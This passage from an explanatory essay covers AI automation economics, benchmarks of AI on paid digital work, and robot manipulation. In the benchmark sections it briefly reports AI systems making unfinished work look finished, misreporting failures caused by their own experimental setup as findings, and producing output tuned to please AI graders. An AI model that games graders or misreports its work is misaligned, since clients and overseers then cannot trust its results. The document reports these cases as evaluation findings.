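Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. They cite a meta-analysis that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3 and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also move tasks from workers to machines. They also note that the share of US business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent since 2000 even though computing power has grown enormously, as we would expect if the elasticity were below one.

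This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below one, but much weaker evidence for a particular number, and the last column shows how much the number matters. Nobody has observed an economy in which a third of all work became free. Epoch AI's most conservative estimate was that automating remote work would double output. Jones and Tonetti's formula for cognitive labour gives a doubling if the elasticity is about 0.63.

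Their historical figures may be more persuasive than the projections. They estimate that the share of tasks done by machines in US private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Over the same period, labour's share of income fell only from 65 to 58 percent. The task shares are rough because they come from asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and label them decade by decade. But if they are roughly right, the US has automated most of the tasks of 1950, and workers still earn most of the income.

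The formula also ignores the fact that people can change jobs. Go back to the two tasks with an elasticity of 0.5, and suppose that one worker did each. If AI provides unlimited design and the designer stays idle, output doubles from 1 to 2. If the designer retrains as an installer, installation doubles as well and output reaches 4. This is above the 1/*h* limit of 2 because each unit of output now uses more design and less installation. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the whole economy, the bottleneck is also weaker the faster workers move into the remaining tasks. Retraining takes time, so output could rise much less in the short run than in the long run.

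### When one bad task spoils the rest

A task can be a weak link because it is done badly, not only because it is in short supply. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a production function in which a product has its full value only if every task succeeds. He named it after the O-ring, the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

Improvements to different parts of a job reinforce each other. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), observes that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. For example, an electrician who raises the success rate of her part of a job from 80 to 90 percent adds 5 percentage points to the success rate of the whole job if everything else goes right half the time, and 10 points if everything else always goes right.

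Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this idea in *O-Ring Automation* to study which tasks a firm would automate. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks she still does. Suppose a job has two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day she spends on it. If she spends half the day on each, the combined quality is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A machine that does one task at quality 0.4 does it worse than she did, but she can now spend the whole day on the other, which raises the combined quality to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If the machine did both tasks at quality 0.4, the combined quality would be only 0.16. Leaving wages aside, the firm should automate only one of the two tasks.

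Gans and Goldfarb call this mechanism "focus" and derive three results from it. The return to automating one task depends on which other tasks machines already do. Firms may have to automate several tasks at once or none, even when machines improve smoothly. And workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that indices that add up the automation risk of separate tasks will overstate how many workers lose their jobs. Imas made a similar objection to counting O*NET tasks, and this model provides a mechanism for it.

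How much a job gains from AI also depends on the order of its tasks. If a person and a machine take turns over ten steps, the work changes hands nine times, and each time someone may have to explain or check it. If the machine does the first five steps and the person the last five, the work changes hands once. Two occupations with the same number of steps suited to AI may therefore gain very different amounts. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as such a sequence and finds some support for the model in how people already use AI, since a step is more likely to go to AI when the neighbouring steps do. The paper also finds that improvements in AI bring uneven gains, because much of the gain may come only when the AI is reliable enough to complete more steps in a row.

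### A thousand steps

The electrician's day had only twenty tasks, and many jobs have far more steps. If a job has 1,000 required steps and a machine gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors, it finishes without a mistake only about 37 percent of the time, since 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37. At 99 percent per step, it does so about 0.004 percent of the time, or in one job out of 23,000. To finish nine jobs in ten without a mistake, the machine must average no more than about one error in 10,000 steps, and showing that it is that reliable takes a great many trials.

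Tradespeople make mistakes much more often than once in 10,000 steps, but they can still build houses because they notice and fix most of them. The same applies to machines. If a machine that is 99 percent reliable at each step detects and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand is left with an error, and its chance of completing a 1,000-step job rises from 0.004 percent to 37 percent. If it repairs 99 errors in 100, the chance is 90 percent. Getting better at noticing mistakes can therefore help as much as making fewer of them.

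Errors take longer to repair when they are found late, though. A reversed connection takes a minute to fix while the socket is open and perhaps a day once the wall is plastered, so the check has to come early. The machine may also miss its own errors for the same reason it made them. If it misreads an unusual cable colour while wiring, it will probably misread it again during inspection. A separate instrument, such as a circuit tester, is a better check because it fails in different ways.

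The time people spend checking and repairing the machine's work counts toward *h*. Suppose the 1,000 steps used to take 500 hours of labour. The machine gets 99 percent of them right, and a person spends an hour repairing each of the ten errors. Those ten hours are 2 percent of the original labour, which limits the speed-up to 50 times. If the person also spends one minute checking every step, the total rises to almost 27 hours, or about 5 percent of the original labour, and the limit drops to 19 times.

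### Changing the work instead

All of these calculations assume a fixed list of tasks, and people who expect faster progress object that the list will change. For example, builders could use factory-made walls with the cable already inside. If people still had to do 10 hours of a 100-hour job, and spent 8 of those hours pulling cable, such walls would cut the human part to 2 hours and raise the limit from 10 times to 50 times. This works better for new houses than for old ones, whose walls are already built.

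Firms can also redraw the boundaries between jobs. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that AI can change which tasks go together in a job without automating any of them, by reducing the context lost when work passes from one person to another. Standardised interfaces, such as a common plug at the edge of every wall panel, can cause firms to reorganise jobs suddenly. The outcome is not always good for workers, since a firm may keep the expert's job and eliminate the less expert one that used to include the automated task.

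Some tasks can disappear. Jones and Tonetti's model does not allow for this, because it defines a task as something that always has to be done, such as tilling the soil, with the ox and the tractor as different ways of doing it. That assumption is reasonable for farming but less convincing for office work, where much of what people do exists to coordinate them with other people.

### If machines can do the remainder too

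The most direct reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would automate the weak links too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would follow under two assumptions. The first is that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing power, including physical work, which computers do by controlling machines. The second is that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Restrepo discloses that he has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

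He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its price rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming extremely expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

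Restrepo proves that machines eventually do every bottleneck task, though people may work alongside them on some. If only people did one of these tasks, it would stay limited by the number of workers while everything else grew with computing power. It would become so valuable that someone would redirect computers to it. Supplementary tasks may stay human forever, because nobody finds them worth the computing power. So even in this model, people may go on working after every bottleneck task has been automated.

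Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, human labour adds to output without being necessary for it. If every task is a bottleneck, output becomes

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the stock of computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* converts computing power into output. A worker earns what it would cost to replace her. If the computers needed to do an electrician's work for an hour could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods, she earns $30 an hour, however rich the economy becomes. Since *Q* keeps growing and *H* does not, labour's share of income falls toward zero.

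Restrepo argues that total wages will not fall below their level before AGI as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. This argument fails if they would have to compete with machines for land or energy, and it applies to total wages, not to each worker's. If computing power is plentiful but machines do not yet know how to do some essential task, the only workers who can do it can earn a large premium for years, then lose it once a machine learns the task.

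The argument depends heavily on the second premise. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers could match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Computing capacity has grown since that estimate was made in 2023, and an AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job. Restrepo describes a long-run limit in which computing power might reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second, but he does not say when the economy would get close to it.

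### Which assumptions decide

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Jones and Tonetti agree that weak links stop mattering once machines can do everything, and in their model growth then explodes. In Restrepo's model, growth does not explode even with full automation, because he takes the growth of computing power as given and output follows it. Restrepo assumes that every essential task becomes automatable, while Jones and Tonetti leave that question open and simulate both cases.

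The speed of automation matters just as much. If machines improve at the rate they have in US business as a whole, Jones and Tonetti find that growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and for about 75 years it makes almost no difference whether the last few percent of tasks can ever be automated. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes in their model become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. They call these numbers preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, cites growth of 13 percent for the fastest scenario and predicts at least 30 percent, mainly because its author expects automation to come sooner.

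Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each camp takes weak links. That seems right, but how seriously someone takes them depends on at least two beliefs, one about how easily people can do without a scarce task and one about how long the task will stay scarce. An optimist could accept an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and still expect very fast growth if she thought robots would master the remaining tasks within ten years.

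The last tasks may take a long time to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which automation depends on accumulating data. Even when this economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks according to a power law. If the share fell in proportion to 1/time, for example, going from 10 percent to 1 percent would take nine times as long as reaching 10 percent did. The result assumes that data is what limits automation, so it would be weaker if an AI could learn a trade from a few examples.

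None of these models can predict which tasks will be automated last. Jones and Tonetti suggest a few that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring a renovated building. They base the list on intuition and give no evidence about what robots can do. In their model, if even a small share of such essential tasks is never automated, growth in income per person eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year.

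## Work done at a computer

Digital work is the easiest kind to test, because a tester can give an AI the same files that a paid professional received and compare the results. Most AI benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule) measure separate skills, but several newer ones use paid work or close imitations of it. Their results seem to conflict. By November 2026, the best AI system could complete about 41 percent of a set of freelance projects to a client's standard. Nine months earlier, a weaker system had matched or beaten professionals on 74 percent of a different set of tasks. Yet none of six leading systems could do one research institute's work to the standard it expects of its staff.

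### Freelance projects as a test

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, the finished work, and the hours and price the professional reported. The AI gets the brief and the input files and has to produce the finished work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI run the test together.

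*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a critique that Epoch AI published in February, describes some of the public examples. In one, the AI has to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds from photographs and animate five of their features, which took a freelancer 60 hours. In another, it has to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments, which took a freelancer 30 hours. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large.

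Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the work they had commissioned. The automation rate is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

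The judges agreed with each other 94.4 percent of the time, but this is limited evidence of their reliability because nearly every project failed in the first round. Two judges who each passed a random 3 percent of projects would also agree about 94 percent of the time. The judges spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each comparison, and Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

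The test covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out:

- physical labour, such as local photography;
- contact with clients, such as tutoring;
- work in a team, such as project management;
- work whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results;
- work that judges can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming.

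Most of these exclusions probably make the test easier for AI, but the last one removes a field in which AI is strong. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Fable 5 completed 65.5 percent of the tasks in a software engineering test, far more than it completed on the freelance projects. The share of remote work that AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than the automation rate of 41 percent.

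### From 6 projects to 99

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. It earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent. Many of the failures were basic. Of the AI deliverables that Mazeika and colleagues analysed, 17.6 percent had corrupt, empty or unusable files and 35.7 percent were incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes, and a house whose appearance changed from one 3D view to the next.

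The record has risen quickly since then. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of projects.

| When | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5 a slightly higher rate of 16.1 percent. That rate covered 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6 percent.

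The November figure comes from the 10 November leaderboard, which the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen reproduced in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 20.8. With only 240 projects, the top score has a sampling error of about six percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is clear but the order of the next two is not. The Center for AI Safety says the record is doubling every three months. The figures fit that so far, but the record can double only once more, because a second doubling would take it past 100 percent.

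The rise is partly due to agents getting more resources and feedback. Brand and Burnham report that each agent had an hour per project in the first evaluations, and Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists a budget of $30. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed and more than 30 professional applications. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. The Center for AI Safety also added a second AI agent to criticise each result as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

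The published results don't cleanly separate the two causes, because they list the older models with their old scores. But more time and software cannot be the whole explanation. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety had already extended the time limit and installed more software when Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 percent. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, although its larger budget may have helped.

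### Longer projects were not harder

METR's time horizon is a popular way to summarise what an AI can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the AI on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the AI's success rate, which we can write as

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the AI succeeds half the time. If *h* is four hours and *β* is 1, for example, it completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks but only 20 percent of 16-hour tasks.

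A time horizon is useful only if success falls as tasks get longer. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a professional, success was flat or rose slightly with length. Fitting METR's curve to a flat trend gives absurd results. If *β* is 0.1 and a system completes 16 percent of 11.5-hour projects, its time horizon would be a few thousandths of a second.

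The likely reason is that the projects involve such different kinds of work. A skilled person may transcribe a piece of music quickly while the AI can't do it at all, yet the AI can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours. Longer coding projects could still be harder than shorter ones, but a sample that mixes coding with music would hide this. The evidence is also limited, since even Fable 5 had only 38 successes across projects of all lengths. The Center for AI Safety expects that the pattern may change as models improve.

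A much larger study from MIT's FutureTech group, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), also found a pattern different from METR's. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of how AI did on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. AI could improve suddenly at a narrow set of tasks, which the study calls a "crashing wave", or gradually at many tasks at once, which it calls a "rising tide". The evidence mostly supported the rising tide. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. An earlier version of the study with about half as many tasks (Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2026) explicitly contrasts this result with METR's work.

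Mertens and colleagues calculate that if recent trends continue, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. The forecast is for "minimally sufficient quality", a lower standard than matching a professional. The tasks also involve only text, so the study includes nothing like the earbud animations.

If success really doesn't depend on length, AI is most worth trying on long, expensive projects. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. Ignoring the cost of checking, this saves money when the AI's attempt costs less than its success rate times the freelancer's price. At Fable 5's success rate of 15.8 percent, the attempt must cost less than $32 on a $200 project and less than $100 on a $633 project. At Fable 5.2's rate, the limits are $83 and $261. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. Most projects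 finished below that, but using Fable 5 probably still wouldn't have saved money on many of the small ones.

### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI agent to do it. The agent opened a model's work and the professional's in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The developers adjusted the agent's strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of the work of four earlier models, close to the human judges' 3.3 percent, and then tried it on two newer models.

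| Model | Human judges | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | About 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | About 2.3 times |

The automated judge ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it may be good enough to track relative progress. But by its scores, AI could do about 18 percent of the projects, when the real figure was under 9 percent.

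In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a designer would normally make from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model and inspect its geometry. Using professional software is one of the weakest skills of current AI agents, so an automated judge tends to miss the same flaws that the AI worker failed to avoid.

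Newer models may also be better at making unfinished work look finished, which would explain why the judge's errors grew. If so, human judges could eventually make the same errors, especially with a limit of 20 minutes per comparison.

### Tests made of office tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of occupations, with 44 largely digital ones drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total, and an average task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a customer quote from a price list. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74 percent, with wins in 60 percent of comparisons and ties in 14 percent.

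APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the recruiting company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take experts about two hours on average, far less than the freelance projects, but the AI has to find the relevant documents among files on unrelated clients and projects. Another AI checks its answer against a list of facts. This is probably more reliable than asking an AI to judge a bathroom design, because the grader only has to recognise whether particular facts are correct. The best score in February was 30 percent, by Opus 4.6.

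Brand and Burnham think these tests are useful, but they don't think even a perfect score on them or on the Remote Labor Index would show that AI can do whole jobs. In these tests, the AI gets its instructions once, works alone and hands in the result, whereas office workers usually have to ask what the client wants and revise their work after feedback. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also give the AI only the information it needs. Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelancers, who often start with little background, but not for office workers, who deal with many files, systems and tasks at once.

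They also found a smaller problem with GDPval. About 5 percent of its tasks are set at a time that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so an AI with web access can look up what happened.

Newer GDPval results are hard to compare with the 74 percent. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but this difference does not measure how close either model comes to a professional.

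### A research institute tests its own work

Epoch AI has tried to test AI on something closer to a whole job by using its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his tasks, including moving an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. The AI moved part of the article but had serious trouble with the footnotes. Ho estimated a 10 percent chance that an AI could do the whole job by the end of 2026, even slowly, and a 50 percent chance by mid-2028.

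By October Epoch had turned this into a regular evaluation of five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research. The AI has to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch scores the results against the requirements it sets for its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

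The requirements that AI misses may be the hardest ones, so the 65 percent doesn't mean that AI can do 65 percent of the work. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had difficulty turning them into practical experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was studying so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures, which its own setup had caused, as an important finding about the models.

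Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 now usually gets it right on the first attempt. Epoch has partly automated this task in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once AI can do them, the average score will underestimate progress.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A week earlier, the Remote Labor Index leaderboard had listed Fable 5.2 as completing 41 percent of the index's projects.

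### One estimate, five tests

To see how all these results can be true, imagine that each test included the electrician's job of pricing the rewiring of a house.

In GDPval, the AI would get a plan of the house and a current price list and return a spreadsheet, which an expert would compare with one made by a professional. Someone would already have worked out what the customer wanted and which documents mattered, so most of the remaining work would be calculation and presentation. In the MIT study, the AI would get a similar problem in text alone, and an experienced worker would judge its answer.

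In APEX-Agents, the AI would have to find the plan and price list in a folder that also contained last year's prices and an unfinished quote for a different house. If it used the old prices, its total would be wrong, even if the estimate looked professional. Its score would also be lower because the developers revised the tasks to make them harder for AI.

In the Remote Labor Index, the estimate would probably be part of a larger project that also included a wiring plan and perhaps a 3D model. If the plan showed 14 sockets but the estimate covered only 12, a client could reject the whole delivery. According to Welingelichte Kringen, AI still has particular difficulty with projects like this, where many files have to agree.

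In Epoch's evaluation, the electrician's firm would set the task. The AI would have to learn from previous estimates how the firm describes its work and how much it allows for unexpected problems behind old walls. If the AI met 13 of the firm's 20 requirements, it would score 65 percent, but the electrician would still have to correct the estimate before sending it.

| Test | Typical human time | Information given to the AI | Standard for success | Best score |
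|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study | About 1.5 hours | Text only | Experienced workers' evaluation | Over 70% (third quarter of 2025) |
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what it needs | Expert prefers it or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Much more than it needs | Facts match a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what it needs | At least as good as the professional's, and a client would accept it | 41.3% (November 2026) |
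| Epoch's own work | Not given | It has to gather context | Every requirement for employees | 65% of requirements (October 2026) |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores are from models released well before Fable 5.2, so the table can't show which test is hardest today. It does show that task length is a poor predictor of the score. The two-hour tasks in APEX-Agents had a much lower success rate in February than the seven-hour tasks in GDPval.

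### What a whole job adds

An AI could score high on all five tests without being tested on much of what people in digital jobs do. Much of a job depends on context that nobody writes down. An account manager may know that a customer always asks for a discount, or that the company is about to stop selling a product. She can also ask a colleague when she is unsure. Most of the tests give the AI a complete set of instructions and no one to ask.

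Judgement is harder to test because often no one has specified the right answer. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many of its own charts as examples and asked for a new one. Fable's chart was cluttered, while the one by Epoch's designer was simple and made its point clearly. The newsletter writer thezvi says in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. This is one user's impression, but if he is right, automated scores could rise without the work becoming more useful.

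None of the five tests measures learning on the job over weeks or months. A new employee may need a lot of help with her first estimate and very little with her fiftieth. To test an AI for this kind of improvement, we would give it a series of related tasks, with feedback after each, and check whether its later work needs fewer corrections. The cluttered chart is not encouraging, because the AI didn't pick up the style even with the examples available.

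Checking one's own work may be the most important of these abilities, because jobs with many steps depend on it so much. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the early failures occurred because agents could not check their work, particularly in architecture and game development. The critic agent helped because AI workers tend to rate their own work too highly, though a second AI is a less independent check than a circuit tester.

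Consistency is also a problem. According to OpenAI figures that IBTimes UK reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial analysis with real spreadsheets and reports. It got each of the others wrong at least once, and an employer who ran it only once would not know which answers to trust.

Brand and Burnham expect that AI systems with very high scores on these tests would change digital jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time producing the work and more time planning it, delegating it and checking the results. Checking could take much longer for some tasks than for others. A manager can see at a glance that a chart is cluttered, but she would have to go through the failed runs herself to discover that GPT-6 Astra had misinterpreted its own experiment.

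## How robots learn to handle objects, and how well they do it

Robots are much worse than people at handling objects, so an AI that can estimate the cost of rewiring a house still can't fit a socket. In early 2026, robots in some warehouses could pick up goods with more than 99 percent reliability, but no robot had come close to assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture.

Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. This works as long as every frame arrives in the same position. The sockets in an old house all sit a little differently, so a robot electrician would have to look at each one and work out how to move.

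### From camera images to movement

Robots that can do this usually run on a robot foundation model, which engineers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The leading type is the vision-language-action model, or VLA. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from a robotics conference in Austin in November 2026, explains that developers start with a general model that reads images and text, then train it to output movements.

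Suppose someone tells a two-armed robot to plug in a charger. The robot goes through the same loop again and again:

1. Cameras on its head and wrists take pictures, and sensors read the positions of its joints.
2. The model receives the pictures, the joint positions and the instruction.
3. It outputs a short sequence of motor commands, called an action chunk, which might cover the next second.
4. The arms carry out the chunk, or the first part of it.
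5. The cameras take new pictures, which show where the charger is now.

We can write one pass through the loop as

(*a*ₜ, …, *a*ₜ₊ₖ₋₁) = π(*o*ₜ, *q*ₜ, *ℓ*),

where *o*ₜ stands for the pictures at time *t*, *q*ₜ for the joint positions, *ℓ* for the instruction, and the *a*'s for the next *k* commands. Roboticists call the function π the policy.

The model outputs several commands at once because it is slow. Suppose the arms need 25 commands per second and the model takes a fifth of a second to run. One command per run would give the arms only five per second, so they would move in jerks, whereas 25 per run is enough for a full second. But if the charger slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arms may follow an outdated plan for most of that second. According to Ji's *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on one family of these models, the central tension in their design is that a large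 model takes time to compute, while objects slip and delays add up.

The models in Ji's tutorial come from Physical Intelligence, a US start-up. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, uses two networks. A language model with four billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction, and an "action expert" with 860 million parameters generates the movements, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

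### Demonstrations and practice

Pretraining on text and images from the web teaches a model what a charger looks like and what "plug in" means, but not how to move. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) explains that people don't post instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Developers therefore continue the pretraining with recordings of robots doing many different tasks.

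Physical Intelligence tested how much these recordings matter by fine-tuning two models on the same set of household tasks. The model pretrained on robot data succeeded in 52 percent of attempts and got 72 percent of the way through a task on average. The other, an ordinary vision-language model, never succeeded and got 9 percent of the way on average. This is fairly strong evidence that pretraining on web data alone wasn't enough for a model of that size.

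Most of the recordings come from teleoperation. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robot policies, used pairs of identical arms. An operator moved the "leader" arm by hand, the "follower" arm copied it, and cameras recorded what happened. Four operators gave 100 demonstrations of each task, averaging about 36 seconds each.

Fine-tuning then adjusts the model until its commands resemble the operator's. In the simplest version, training minimises the average of

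‖π(*o*, *q*, *ℓ*) − *a*‖²

over all the recorded moments, where *a* is what the operator did. The amount of data can be surprisingly small. Physical Intelligence taught a robot to turn a sock inside out with 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recording.

A well-known weakness of imitation is that the operator rarely makes the robot's mistakes, so the training data rarely shows how to correct them. If the gripper drifts a few millimetres, the camera images no longer look like those in the training data, so the next movement is likely to be worse, and the error grows. Chen and colleagues name poor correction of such errors and poor control of contact between objects as the two main reasons why policies fail at precise tasks.

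Reinforcement learning can help because the robot practises the task. It makes many attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful movements more likely. Physical Intelligence introduced this method in November 2025 with its π\*0.6 model. The company claimed that its latest model could double a robot's throughput (The Robot Report, *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models*, 2025). The sock-turning robot learned mainly from demonstrations, so Physical Intelligence's methods could achieve more than 52 percent.

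Practice on a real robot is slow, since someone has to reset the task after every attempt. In a system called ENPIRE, which its developers described in June 2026, AI coding agents reset the task, check the result, read the logs of failed attempts and rewrite the training code. According to *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, teams of agents came up with different training methods, tried them on real robots and kept the changes that raised the success rate.

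### What robots could do in February 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. They placed each task in one of five categories: early research, significant limits in the lab, validated in the lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. They counted only robots that act without human control, and judged each task by the best robot for it, whatever its shape. The table shows the 11 tasks that mainly require manipulation.

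| Task | Category | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place goods of varying weight and fragility | Production | Over 99% reliable in warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | 95% accurate over an uncut hour, at a quarter of human speed |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Works in unfamiliar homes, but often not on the first try |
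| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Only easily accessible ports |
| Insert small objects, such as keys | Significant limits | 3–5 times slower than people, with no new locks |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Separate parts of the job |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits | No robot has closed the bag |
| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills, and water on the leaves |
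| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | One type of plank; a person drives the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single dishes or steps |

The other three tasks were carrying a person through a building, delivering food and inspecting things underwater. All had reached pilot or production deployment. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision than handling objects, because a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

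The warehouse figure is less certain than it looks, because it comes from interviews with roboticists rather than published tests. But the robots have proved useful. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that stows items on shelves, works at close to human speed and calls for help when it can't handle something. It works in an area without people, which Amazon could design around the robot.

The results on cables matter most for the electrician. One robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, but took 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99 percent reliability, which would be impressive because flexible cables twist and sag. In both cases, though, the robot could easily see and reach the port. No robot had attempted the full PC task, in which the case is cramped and partly hides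 the ports. A cavity behind a kitchen wall is harder still to see into and reach.

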